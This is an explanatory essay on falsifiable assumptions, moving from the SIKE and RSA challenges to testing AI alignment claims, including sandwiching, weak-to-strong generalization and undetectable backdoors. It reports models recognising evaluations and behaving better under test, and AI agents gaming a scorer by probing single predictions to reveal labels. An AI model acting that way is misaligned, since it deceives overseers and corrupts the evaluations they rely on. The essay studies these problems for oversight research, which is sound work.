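SIKE was a candidate for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. It used a key exchange called SIDH, which David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In June 2021 Microsoft published two deliberately small instances, built on primes of 182 and 217 bits, and offered $5,000 and $50,000 for solving them. Microsoft could check an answer by comparing its hash with a published value. Microsoft's *SIKE Cryptographic Challenge* (2021) also required solvers to describe in detail their algorithm and the computing resources they used.

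Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto claimed the smaller prize within three months. *Revisiting Meet-in-the-Middle Cryptanalysis of SIDH/SIKE with Application to the $IKEp182 Challenge* (Udovenko and Vitto, 2021) describes their method, a known one that searches from both ends of a secret path until the searches meet. The work such generic attacks require grows roughly as the fourth root of the prime, to about 2⁵⁴ for a 217-bit prime and 2¹⁰⁸ for the 434-bit prime in the smallest version of SIKE meant for real use, so their success was no reason to doubt the full-size scheme. On 5 July 2022 the US standards agency NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its selection process.

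Seventeen days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru claimed the larger prize with an attack that also broke every full-size version. They posted the attack at the end of July as *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2022).

SIDH uses an enormous network of elliptic curves connected by maps called isogenies. Alice and Bob start at the same public curve, and each takes a secret walk and publishes the curve where it ends. To reach a shared curve, they must also publish where their walks send certain points. In Castryck and Decru's attack, the attacker guesses a few of Bob's steps and uses the published points to construct a related walk among two-dimensional surfaces. By a 1997 theorem of Ernst Kani, a correct guess makes this walk end at a surface that splits into two curves, which almost never happens after a wrong guess.

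The attacker can therefore confirm Bob's walk a little at a time. If the walk has 67 steps with three choices at each, there are about 10³² possible walks, but someone who can confirm each step separately needs only about 200 checks.

Outsiders confirmed the result almost immediately. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) presents a demonstration, prepared for 1 August, in which the code solved the 217-bit challenge in under five minutes on one processor core. NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* describes a reimplementation that was faster than the original. Castryck and Decru (2023) had also reduced their own running times by the time of their conference talk.

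| Target | First version, July 2022 | NCC Group | Castryck and Decru, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182-bit challenge | not listed | not listed | 55 seconds |
| 217-bit challenge | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | 85 seconds |
| SIKE, 434 bits | 62 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| SIKE, 751 bits | 20 hours 37 minutes | 1–2 hours | 3 hours 15 minutes |

Falsifiability worked as intended here. Anyone with the code could see within hours that the assumption was false, whereas refuting KEA2 required a proof. But there was no warning from the challenge beforehand. Jao called the approach "really unexpected", according to Tom's Hardware's *Single-Core PC Breaks Post-Quantum Encryption Candidate Algorithm in One Hour*.

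Goldwasser and Kalai's principle might have given some warning of the attack on SIDH. Hiroshi Onuki of the University of Tokyo, in slides titled *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* (小貫, 2022), distinguishes two problems. The first is to find an isogeny between two given curves, which the attack did not solve. It solved the second, which also supplies extra points. Those points were there only because the protocol needed them. Schemes that don't publish such points, including CSIDH and SQISign, survived.

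### What the RSA challenges recorded

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, published a list of numbers for anyone to factor, with prizes of up to $200,000. *Integer Factoring Records*, a web page hosted by the French laboratory Loria, gives the dates they were factored, up to 2020. Gudipati (2026) confirms the date for RSA-260 in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*.

| Factored | Number | Decimal digits |
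|---|---|---|
| December 2003 | RSA-576 | 174 |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 |

Some RSA numbers are named for their length in digits and others for their length in bits. Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer, reportedly also factored the 270-digit RSA-896 in September 2026. The source, Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026), is a repost that gives few details.

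The factoring record grew by about four digits a year, and the numbers in use have 617 digits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a key the size of RSA-260 offers 74 bits of security. NIST puts 2,048-bit keys at about 112 bits, so by these estimates breaking one would take about 275 billion times as much work. Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, said in a UC San Diego news release that regular records are needed to update key-size recommendations. SIKE's users had no such series of records to follow, and larger keys would not have protected them.

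However, the solvers all used versions of the number field sieve, so their records show how far people have pushed one algorithm. A better algorithm could cause a sudden jump after years of gradual progress.

The records also concern only factoring. In autumn 2026, researchers from UC San Diego and Inria Nancy, including Heninger, described a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring. The attacker needs temporary access to a device that applies the private key directly to any number it receives, without the padding that common signature formats add. After very many requests, the attacker can forge signatures offline. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that the attack takes about 1,380 core-years for 1,024-bit keys, compared with at least 500,000 for factoring. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and the researchers consider the attack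 impractical against the common formats. But the factoring challenges could have run for another twenty years without revealing this weakness, because solvers can't send requests to a device that holds the private key.

### When the person who finds a break keeps quiet

An unsolved challenge is evidence for an assumption only to the extent that a solver would have come forward. If there were a 90 per cent chance that someone would have found any existing flaw by now, the lack of a published flaw would multiply the odds in the assumption's favour by ten if the finder was certain to publish, but by only about 1.8 if the finder had an even chance of publishing.

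Douglas Wikström doubts that people who break assumptions will share what they know. *Anomalous Look at Provable Security* (Wikström, 2019) also describes how someone could do damage by announcing a break without saying which assumption had broken. The attacker, Jenny, takes fresh instances of several problems assumed to be hard and gives a zero-knowledge proof that she can solve at least one of them. Everyone else then knows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which.

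Suppose you thought two assumptions each had a 1 per cent chance of being broken, and one of them protects data worth $10 million. Your expected loss was $100,000. After Jenny's announcement it is about $5 million, even if she broke the other assumption. A signature scheme has the further problem that other people must trust it. Bob could disown a contract he signed by pointing out that somebody might have forged his signature.

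Something similar happened in December 2026, after the rumours about RSA-2048. *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？* (路老闆, 2026) recounts that the US National Security Agency announced that AI companies had told the government of findings that affect the security of some current cryptographic systems, but didn't say which. The *Financial Times* cited unnamed sources who said that RSA was unaffected, while the head of the internet company Cloudflare advised an administrator to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. No authority, company or research team had announced a break of RSA-2048.

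The usual answer to worries about secrecy is that researchers are rewarded for disclosing what they find. Castryck and Decru received $50,000 and the best paper award at a leading conference. They also had reason to hurry, since *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Maino, Martindale and colleagues, 2023) shows that a second team had nearly the same idea. The teams were not wholly independent, because Luciano Maino had worked with Castryck and Decru on a related project. Credit can be enough without money. Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* reports that a team factored RSA-768 after the prize had lapsed. TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, has offered prizes for theoretical work on the McEliece cryptosystem as well as for solved instances, which rewards people for publishing an idea before it amounts to a break. The Alignment Research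 Center has also offered prizes for work on its own open problems.

These incentives probably work best when keeping an attack secret has little value. SIKE was only a candidate standard, so a secret attack on it offered little to steal. An intelligence service that could factor 2,048-bit numbers would lose far more by publishing than any prize could repay.

### Too many assumptions?

Each new assumption also competes for the attention of people who could break it. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, mathematicians known for their work on elliptic-curve cryptography, began a long dispute about security proofs with their 2007 article *Another look at "provable security"*. In a later essay, they complained that newcomers expect proofs to rely on a few natural, well-studied problems but find a large collection of contrived ones.

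Wikström defends security proofs against this sort of criticism by arguing that cryptography is a branch of mathematics, so its results needn't be realistic if they deepen our understanding of computation and knowledge. A weak assumption such as "one-way functions exist" is also robust, since there are many candidate functions and designers can replace one that fails. This is a good defence of the theory, but Wikström accepts much of the criticism when it comes to practice. He calls constructions that need problems with special properties "fragile", because no substitute is ready if the problem turns out to be easy, and he urges caution before using them in anything long-lived.

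He recommends combiners, which join several schemes so that the result stays secure as long as enough of them do. If two schemes each have a 1 per cent chance of failing and only one has to survive, the chance that the combination fails is 0.01 per cent, provided the failures are independent. Factoring and discrete logarithms would be a poor pair, since an advance on one often helps with the other.

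Someone deciding whether to rely on an assumption should therefore ask more than whether a break could be demonstrated:

- Would the problem interest people who had never heard of the scheme? The plain isogeny problem might, but the version with extra points existed for SIDH's sake.
- Have capable people attacked it for years, and would they have gained by publishing? Naor's classes leave out this history.
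- Have attacks improved gradually? Users of RSA could respond to each record with longer keys. (This is only modest comfort, because SIDH also looked stable until July 2022.)
- Is there a replacement that relies on a different problem?

Factoring does well on all of these, but Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer would break it. NIST plans to disallow RSA under its standards after 2035.

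## How can the test be put to conjectures about trained AI models?

Naor hoped to extend his approach beyond mathematics. One of his open problems concerned human users, who are often called the weakest link in a secure system. He asked for falsifiable assumptions about what users can do, so that designers could prove systems secure under those assumptions. He did not discuss trained AI models, and the six questions and four grades below are this reference's adaptation of his idea.

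Suppose a company trains a model to review software for security flaws. Experts can establish which flaws a 1,000-line program contains, so the company rewards the model for reporting them. It then relies on the model to review programs of a million lines, which no team can check completely. The company is assuming that the model's skill carries over from short programs to long ones. To test an assumption like this, you need answers to six questions:

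1. What are its quantifiers? The claim might be about this one model, every model trained the same way, most of them, or some model that a better method could produce.
2. What does the test sample? It might draw new programs, new training runs or both, and they should come from the population that the claim is about.
3. Who can verify a counterexample, and from what ground truth? Nobody can show that the model missed a flaw without knowing that the flaw was there.
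4. What does checking cost? It might take a stranger five minutes on a laptop, or it might require training another large model.
5. What failure rate counts? "Reliable" could mean missing one flaw in a hundred or one in a million.
6. Would a refutation break the assumption that the safety proposal needs? The counterexamples to evasive LWE used samplers that no real scheme relied on. A missed flaw in a programming language that the company never uses would matter just as little.

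### Four versions of one claim

The answers depend heavily on wording. Here are four versions of the company's claim, one for each checkability grade.

| Grade | How a stranger checks a refutation | Version of the claim | Nearest of Naor's classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaply checkable | Examines an exhibit, without repeating the critic's work | This model misses no exploitable flaw | Efficiently falsifiable or falsifiable |
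| Checkable by rerunning | Repeats the training or the test, with the right answers to hand | Models trained this way report 99 per cent of flaws in 1,000-line programs | Somewhat falsifiable |
| Checkable only by proxy | Repeats a test in a stand-in setting, then judges whether the result carries over | Models trained this way report 99 per cent of flaws in million-line programs | No counterpart |
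| Not checkable as stated | Cannot, because no particular result would count as a refutation | Some way of training produces a reliable reviewer | None of his classes |

The claim that the model misses nothing is almost certainly false, but it is the easiest to test. A critic who finds a flaw in a program the model approved can publish code that exploits the flaw, and anyone can run that code.

The 99 per cent claims are more believable but harder to test, because calculating a rate requires a complete list of flaws. Experts can compile such a list for 1,000 lines but not for a million. The company could instead plant flaws in long programs and count how many the model reports. This would be a proxy experiment, a test in a stand-in setting where the ground truth is known. Missing half the planted flaws would count against the company's claim only if those flaws are about as hard to spot as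 the ones programmers make by accident.

### One failed method, or every method

If a method fails on a set of tasks in one good experiment, that refutes the claim "this method works on these tasks." It doesn't refute "some method works," and neither would a hundred such failures, because the next method might still succeed.

The conjecture that for every capable model, some method of supervision works has the same structure as the knowledge-of-exponent assumption and is hard to refute for the same reason. A critic could present a model that nobody has managed to supervise, but would still have to show that no method could work.

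A company that deploys a model depends on the specific method it used, so the claim that some method works would not protect its customers, even if true. Anyone who makes such a claim can usually make it testable by naming the method, the budget and the date by which the method must work.

To test a conjecture about what training "usually" produces, the critic has to estimate how often it produces bad models. Somebody first has to specify how frequent bad models must be for the conjecture to count as false.

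### The cost of 299 clean runs

Suppose the company claims that fewer than 1 per cent of its training runs produce a bad reviewer. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the probability that n independent runs all went well would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at 299 runs. So 299 runs without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs for the same confidence.

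The number of clean runs needed is inversely proportional to the rate being ruled out. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 clean runs, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. Naor used a hash function to avoid this growth when he tested factoring, but nobody has a similar shortcut for training runs.

Refuting the company's claim can take far fewer runs. If the true rate were 1 per cent, two or more failures in ten runs would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time. A critic who sees two failures in ten therefore has a strong case if those were the only runs, but no case if they were the worst ten picked from a thousand.

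What counts as a run depends on the claim. Testing a claim about one finished model means giving that model 299 programs, but testing a claim about a training method means training 299 models, each from a fresh random start. If training each model costs $1 million, the test costs $299 million, which few laboratories would pay. Researchers usually train smaller models instead, so the result is only a proxy for what would happen with large ones.

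### Sandwiching

Many alignment conjectures concern supervisors who can't tell whether a model's answer is right. Researchers usually test these by proxy, in an experiment called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. The non-expert supervises the model using the method under test, without ever seeing the expert's answers. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) explains that researchers measure the method by the gap between the results of non-expert and expert supervision. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, credits the technique to Cotra in 2021 and notes a precursor in work by Irving and Askell in 2019.

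The software company could have students supervise the model on 1,000-line programs while experts keep the list of flaws. If the students' model does nearly as well as one the experts trained, the method passes. If it does much worse, the experts can publish their list, and other programmers can confirm the failure.

Sandwiching needs an expert who can reliably evaluate the model's work, and as models improve, fewer tasks have such an expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) suggests a partial remedy, which is to use specialists who don't know the right answer but can often say that one of the options is wrong. A cardiologist, for instance, might rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has.

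Ruling out some wrong answers can be enough to estimate a model's error rate. Suppose each question has four options, and the specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, it will choose the excluded option a third of the time. If it chooses excluded options on 5 per cent of the questions, it is probably wrong on about 15 per cent of them. The estimate depends on the exclusions being random, but specialists may find it easiest to exclude options that the model would never choose.

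### No longer keys, and always something else to blame

A cryptographer who worries about progress in factoring can use longer keys. Key length is a security parameter, a number that a designer can increase to make an attacker's work much harder while adding little work for honest users. Conjectures about training have no such number. Model size does not qualify, because a larger model is a more capable adversary if training goes wrong.

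Cryptographers can also assume a limit on the attacker's computing time. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, adamShimi (2022) writes that he knows of no such limit for future AI systems tighter than the laws of physics. He thinks researchers should design for the unlimited case, justify a limit, or enforce one, and he warns against assuming a limit only because it makes a proof possible.

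The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine described a further difficulty, which applies to science in general. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions, and any of these may be at fault if the prediction fails. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suspected an unseen planet rather than an error in Newton's law of gravity, and they found Neptune. They later proposed another unseen planet to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but that time Newton's law was at fault.

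If a supervision method fails in a sandwiching experiment, its defenders can say, perhaps rightly, that the model was too small, that training stopped too early or that the supervisors were careless. If the expert-supervised version of the same model learns the task, the model wasn't too small. To deal with the other explanations, both sides need to agree beforehand on how large the model must be, how long to train it and how to choose the supervisors.

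### When the model recognises the test

A language model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, whereas a machine that factors numbers can't treat a published challenge differently from any other modulus.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models. The researchers collected 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use, and asked each model which were which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.89, meaning that for a random pair with one transcript of each kind, it would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The lowest score was 0.76. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

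Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real cases, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It then misbehaves in only 0.2 per cent of tests. The chance that it passes all 299 tests is about 55 per cent, compared with 0.24 per cent for a model that can't recognise tests. The 299 clean runs are therefore evidence about how the model behaves in tests, but only weak evidence about how it behaves elsewhere.

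Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, and a model can recognise one without acting on it. But they cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness and safety-relevant behaviour changed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity found such signals in all six models examined.

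Models sometimes say, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are lower bounds on how often it recognises one. Li and colleagues treat the rate under direct questioning as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. They acknowledge that this assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

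Their measurements also show how much side conditions can matter. GPT-5.4 classified almost none of the transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but about nine in ten when asked about their origin. Which model had produced the real-use transcripts accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in scores, enough to change how the models ranked.

More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task has reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details.

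### Limits on proving that a model is safe

Sampling can miss rare failures, so it would be better to prove that a model never misbehaves, but complexity theory limits how far this can go. Scott Aaronson mentions in *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on an October 2025 talk, that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input makes a given neural network output 1. Unless P = NP, no method can decide this quickly for every network. But someone who finds such an input has refuted the claim that none exists, and anyone with the network can check this by running it once.

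In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) combines several known results of this kind and argues that no procedure can certify every aligned system, reject every misaligned one and always finish in reasonable time. For architectures that can carry out any computation, no algorithm can always give the right verdict, even with unlimited time. She acknowledges that deployed language models aren't in this category, because their memory and numerical precision are finite.

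Her simplest example is a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Two systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on numbers between those values, so a finite set of tests can't distinguish them unless it includes a number in that range.

The argument is sound for someone who can only run tests. But someone who could read the system's code would see the threshold immediately, so the example does not show that inspecting a model's internals is futile. NP-hardness is also about the worst case, and developers only need to verify the networks they train.

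Partial guarantees are still possible. Agarwal trained a tiny network to keep its output above 0.5 for all inputs in a certain region. A fast method that never certifies a false claim confirmed this for 49 per cent of the region, but was inconclusive when applied to 64 per cent or more. For a language model, it is also difficult to define the region and to state mathematically what counts as misbehaviour.

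### Backdoors that only their author can demonstrate

A dishonest developer could make verification even harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* (2022), which Goldwasser co-wrote, describes how a model's trainer could keep a secret key for altering any input so that the model's answer changes. In one construction, the trainer runs a standard algorithm on the real data and tampers only with the algorithm's random choices. If a problem related to learning with errors is hard to solve, nobody can efficiently distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly, even by examining all its internal numbers.

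This matters for alignment because a deceptive model, which behaves well until it sees an opportunity to misbehave, is a bit like a model with a backdoor. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* develops the comparison and says that the 2022 result seems bleak.

Researchers have since questioned how much the 2022 result achieves. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that for the construction based on learning with errors, someone without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that work even better than the key holder's. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing this. So even if the key is undetectable, it gives its owner no special power. Aaronson also mentions technical issues with the 2022 paper and thinks more work is needed.

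Bogdanov and colleagues offer a different backdoor that does give its owner an advantage. It applies to networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input. Suppose this layer calculated only 2.1a + 3b − 5.1c. Adding 1 to each of a, b and c would leave the result unchanged, so the network would give the same output for both inputs. In a large random matrix, finding a change that has almost no effect is as hard as certain lattice problems. But the trainer can choose the change first and then generate a matrix for which it has almost no effect. The resulting network is so close to an honestly generated one that even someone with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell whether the trainer had done this.

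Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such pairs of inputs, though nobody can find them. The claim "no two different inputs give almost the same output" is therefore false for all these networks. Anyone given such a pair could easily check it by running the network on both inputs. But only a dishonest trainer could produce one, and that trainer has every reason to keep it secret. An outsider could search for years, find nothing and wrongly conclude that the claim was probably true.

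The result holds only if later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much and inputs are whole numbers, and the backdoor only makes different inputs look alike. Bogdanov and colleagues say that others have used program obfuscation to extend undetectable backdoors to some language models, but only if even the honest models contain obfuscated circuits. Aaronson points out that a backdoor may be removable even if nobody can detect it. A user with the resources to retrain the network with a new random first layer would remove this one.

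### Can researchers test systems that don't exist yet?

adamShimi argues that alignment lacks several things that make ordinary testing work. The systems that cause most concern don't exist yet, so nobody can experiment on them. When they do exist, the first failure could be catastrophic. The engineers of the Apollo programme could test a part until it broke, fix it and test it again, but an alignment researcher might not get a second try. He also expects powerful systems to bring about situations that are very unlikely today, so a model's average behaviour now may be a poor guide.

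Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely a matter of "trying stuff out and seeing what works", and he also worries that such methods will stop working against a superintelligence. He would like theorems about how models behave on inputs unlike any in their training data, but hardly any such theorems exist.

Others, as adamShimi acknowledges, regularly cite the lack of access to future systems as a reason to concentrate on existing ones instead. Geologists and evolutionary biologists can't rerun the events they study either, but they still find evidence that refutes their hypotheses. Some behaviour that was mostly hypothetical when he wrote in 2022 can now be studied in experiments, including models behaving well because they recognise that they are being tested.

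Researchers can also test a conjecture on each new model. For example, they could predict that a method's failure rate will stay below 2 per cent in the next generation, and publish the prediction before anyone trains the model. A higher rate would refute it. A series of successful predictions would be good evidence that the method's performance changes gradually. It would be much weaker evidence of how the method would perform on a model that had a sudden new ability or had learned to recognise the tests. The latter is a particular concern because the newest models in Li and colleagues' study were the best at telling tests from real use.

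SIKE's sudden collapse is the kind of surprise that worries adamShimi. But ordinary testing worked in that case, because cryptographers could drop SIKE and use something else.

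## Could an experiment refute weak-to-strong generalization?

The term "weak-to-strong generalization" covers several claims about a capable model learning a task from a weaker supervisor. Experiments have already refuted some of the bolder claims, but no number of failed experiments would refute others.

Developers steer today's language models largely by having people rate the models' answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. People would often misrate a million-line program because nobody can check it completely.

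### A small model teaches a larger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. Their experiment has three steps:

1. Train a small model on a task using correct labels, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
2. Train a larger model on the small model's labels. The larger model is the student, and the small one is its supervisor.
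3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, which represents what the larger model can do when taught properly.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures success by the performance gap recovered (PGR), defined as (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak). If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 90 per cent and the student scores 78 per cent, the student has recovered 18 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

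A student model could do better than the labels it learns from, because it may need them only to identify the task. A large language model has already learned a great deal from its earlier training on text. Similarly, if a beginner in Italian marked a hundred sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, a fluent speaker could probably work out what the marks were for and ignore the wrong ones.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, students almost always beat their supervisors. The PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when the supervisor was not much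 smaller than the student.

The third task was reward modelling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to alignment work. It also gave the worst results. Its PGR was about 0.1 and almost never exceeded 0.2.

Some simple changes to the training improved the results. An auxiliary confidence loss rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, though it slightly hurt smaller students. For chess, PGR improved when the supervisor trained a slightly larger model, which then trained a larger one, and so on. For reward modelling, training the student on the conversations first, without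 the ratings, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. None of these methods worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues did not recommend deploying any of them.

They also listed ways in which their experiment differs from people supervising a superhuman model:

- The student had no particular practice at predicting a small model's mistakes. A future model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, which would make them easier to copy.
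- The student had probably read human answers to similar questions during its earlier training. A superhuman model may know things that no human ever wrote down, and these may be harder to draw out.
- Future models may be built differently and have different inductive biases.

An image experiment partly addressed the concern that students had already seen the answers in their earlier reading. The student was a vision model trained on pictures without labels, and its supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet scored 56.6 per cent, the student 64.2 and the ceiling 74.9, for a PGR of about 0.42. So students can recover part of the gap without having seen answers beforehand, at least on tasks that people can do.

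### What later experiments found

In the main 2023 experiments, the supervisor labelled the same kind of examples it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a supervisor on ordinary photographs and had it label corrupted ones. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. This matters for alignment because people supervising a superhuman model would often be judging unfamiliar material.

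Jeon and colleagues also propose a partial repair called RAVEN, which uses several supervisors and lets the student learn how much weight to give each, starting with examples on which they all agree. RAVEN raised the average PGR from 0.02 to 0.16 on wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from a different period. Its PGR was much higher on product reviews by unfamiliar reviewers, ranging from 0.54 to 0.86 depending on the models.

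Other methods try to identify reliable labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives more weight to labels the supervisor is confident about. In tests on four discussion forums, this raised the average score only from 55.8 to 56.6. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the whole problem as one of selecting correct labels and describes the resulting generalization as "near-lossless" in its subtitle.

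*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), published by Anthropic, describes a recent experiment in which AI agents did the research themselves, using a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers. Two of the paper's researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at a cost of about $18,000, reached 0.97. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, summarized the result as "automated research beats humans".

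One of the agents' methods, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong, using the supervisor's confidence and the larger model's own predictions. The student then learns from the corrected labels, and its answers help correct them again.

The 0.97 is probably too high as an estimate of how the method would do on new data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. They also changed one prediction at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had not anticipated these tricks.

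They then tried two of the methods on mathematics and programming tasks. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on programming. They also adapted the method with the PGR of 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems, but it gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out the larger model's opinions well enough, so a better attempt might succeed.

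### Why disagreement can be a good sign

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) offers an explanation for the improvement. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the student's "misfit", which is how far the student's predictions still differ from the supervisor's labels after training.

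Suppose a student has to price two houses that are identical in every respect it can take into account, so it must give both the same price. Each is really worth $400,000. The supervisor prices them at $700,000 and $300,000, and the closest the student can get to these labels is $500,000 for both. In units of $100,000:

- The supervisor's errors are 3 and −1, so its mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5.
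- The student's errors are both 1, so its mean squared error is 1.
- The student differs from the labels by 2 each time, so the misfit is 4, exactly the amount by which the error fell.

The student improved because it could not reproduce the supervisor's inconsistency. If the supervisor had priced both houses at $500,000, the student would have copied those prices perfectly, and the misfit and the gain would both have been zero.

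The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. You can picture the predictions the student can make as a flat surface, and the supervisor's labels as a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface nearest to those labels. If the truth lies on the surface, the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at a right angle. The squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then the sum of the other two squared distances.

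The theorem makes four assumptions. First, the task is to predict numbers, with errors measured by their squares. Second, any average of two functions the student could learn is also a function it could learn. This holds if training adjusts only the last layer of a network, but usually not otherwise. Third, training finds the best possible fit to the labels. Fourth, the true function is one the student could learn.

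If the student can't represent the truth, its disagreement with the supervisor can be harmful. Suppose the houses really were worth $700,000 and $300,000 because the cheaper one has a leaking roof, which the student ignores. Then the supervisor was right, and the misfit of 4 measures how much worse the student is than the supervisor. Charikar and colleagues found this reversal when they trained the worse model on labels from the better one.

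Data can show that a proved theorem doesn't apply to a given pair of models, though they can't contradict the theorem itself. Anyone with the true answers can measure the gain and the misfit, and if the gain is clearly smaller than the misfit, at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In one experiment, Charikar and colleagues predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Their best student model had an error of 1.07, above the exact bound of 0.90. The errors exceeded the bound for all eight supervisors they list.

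A second version of their theorem allows for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth. It adds error terms whose size is known only up to an unspecified constant, so no single measurement could conflict with it. The theory still correctly identified the best of the eight students, and in simulations the gain closely matched the misfit.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which most of the experiments use. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) observes that earlier theories each give the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or early stopping. It derives explicit thresholds, and in one case the student improves only if the number of labels falls within a certain range.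 A prediction like that is easier to test than a bound with unspecified constants.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

The main objection to weak-to-strong generalization is that training rewards the student for matching its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, a sufficiently capable student should learn to predict exactly what its supervisor would answer, and the PGR would be zero. Researchers call a model that predicts human supervisors' answers in this way a human simulator, and the central worry about training models to report honestly is that it will produce one.

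Burns and colleagues found signs of such copying. In many cases, their students agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which can happen only if they repeat some of its mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) found the same pattern in a mathematical model of training, where the student corrects labels early but can get worse if training continues.

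In reply, defenders can point out that larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy. The confidence loss reduced copying further. If both trends continued, imitation would become less of a problem as models improved.

But this may be because a small language model makes peculiar mistakes that are hard for a larger one to predict. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme alternative by adding a remark to every question, such as "I think this is correct," that gave the supervisor's answer. The student could then imitate its supervisor just by reading the remark. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

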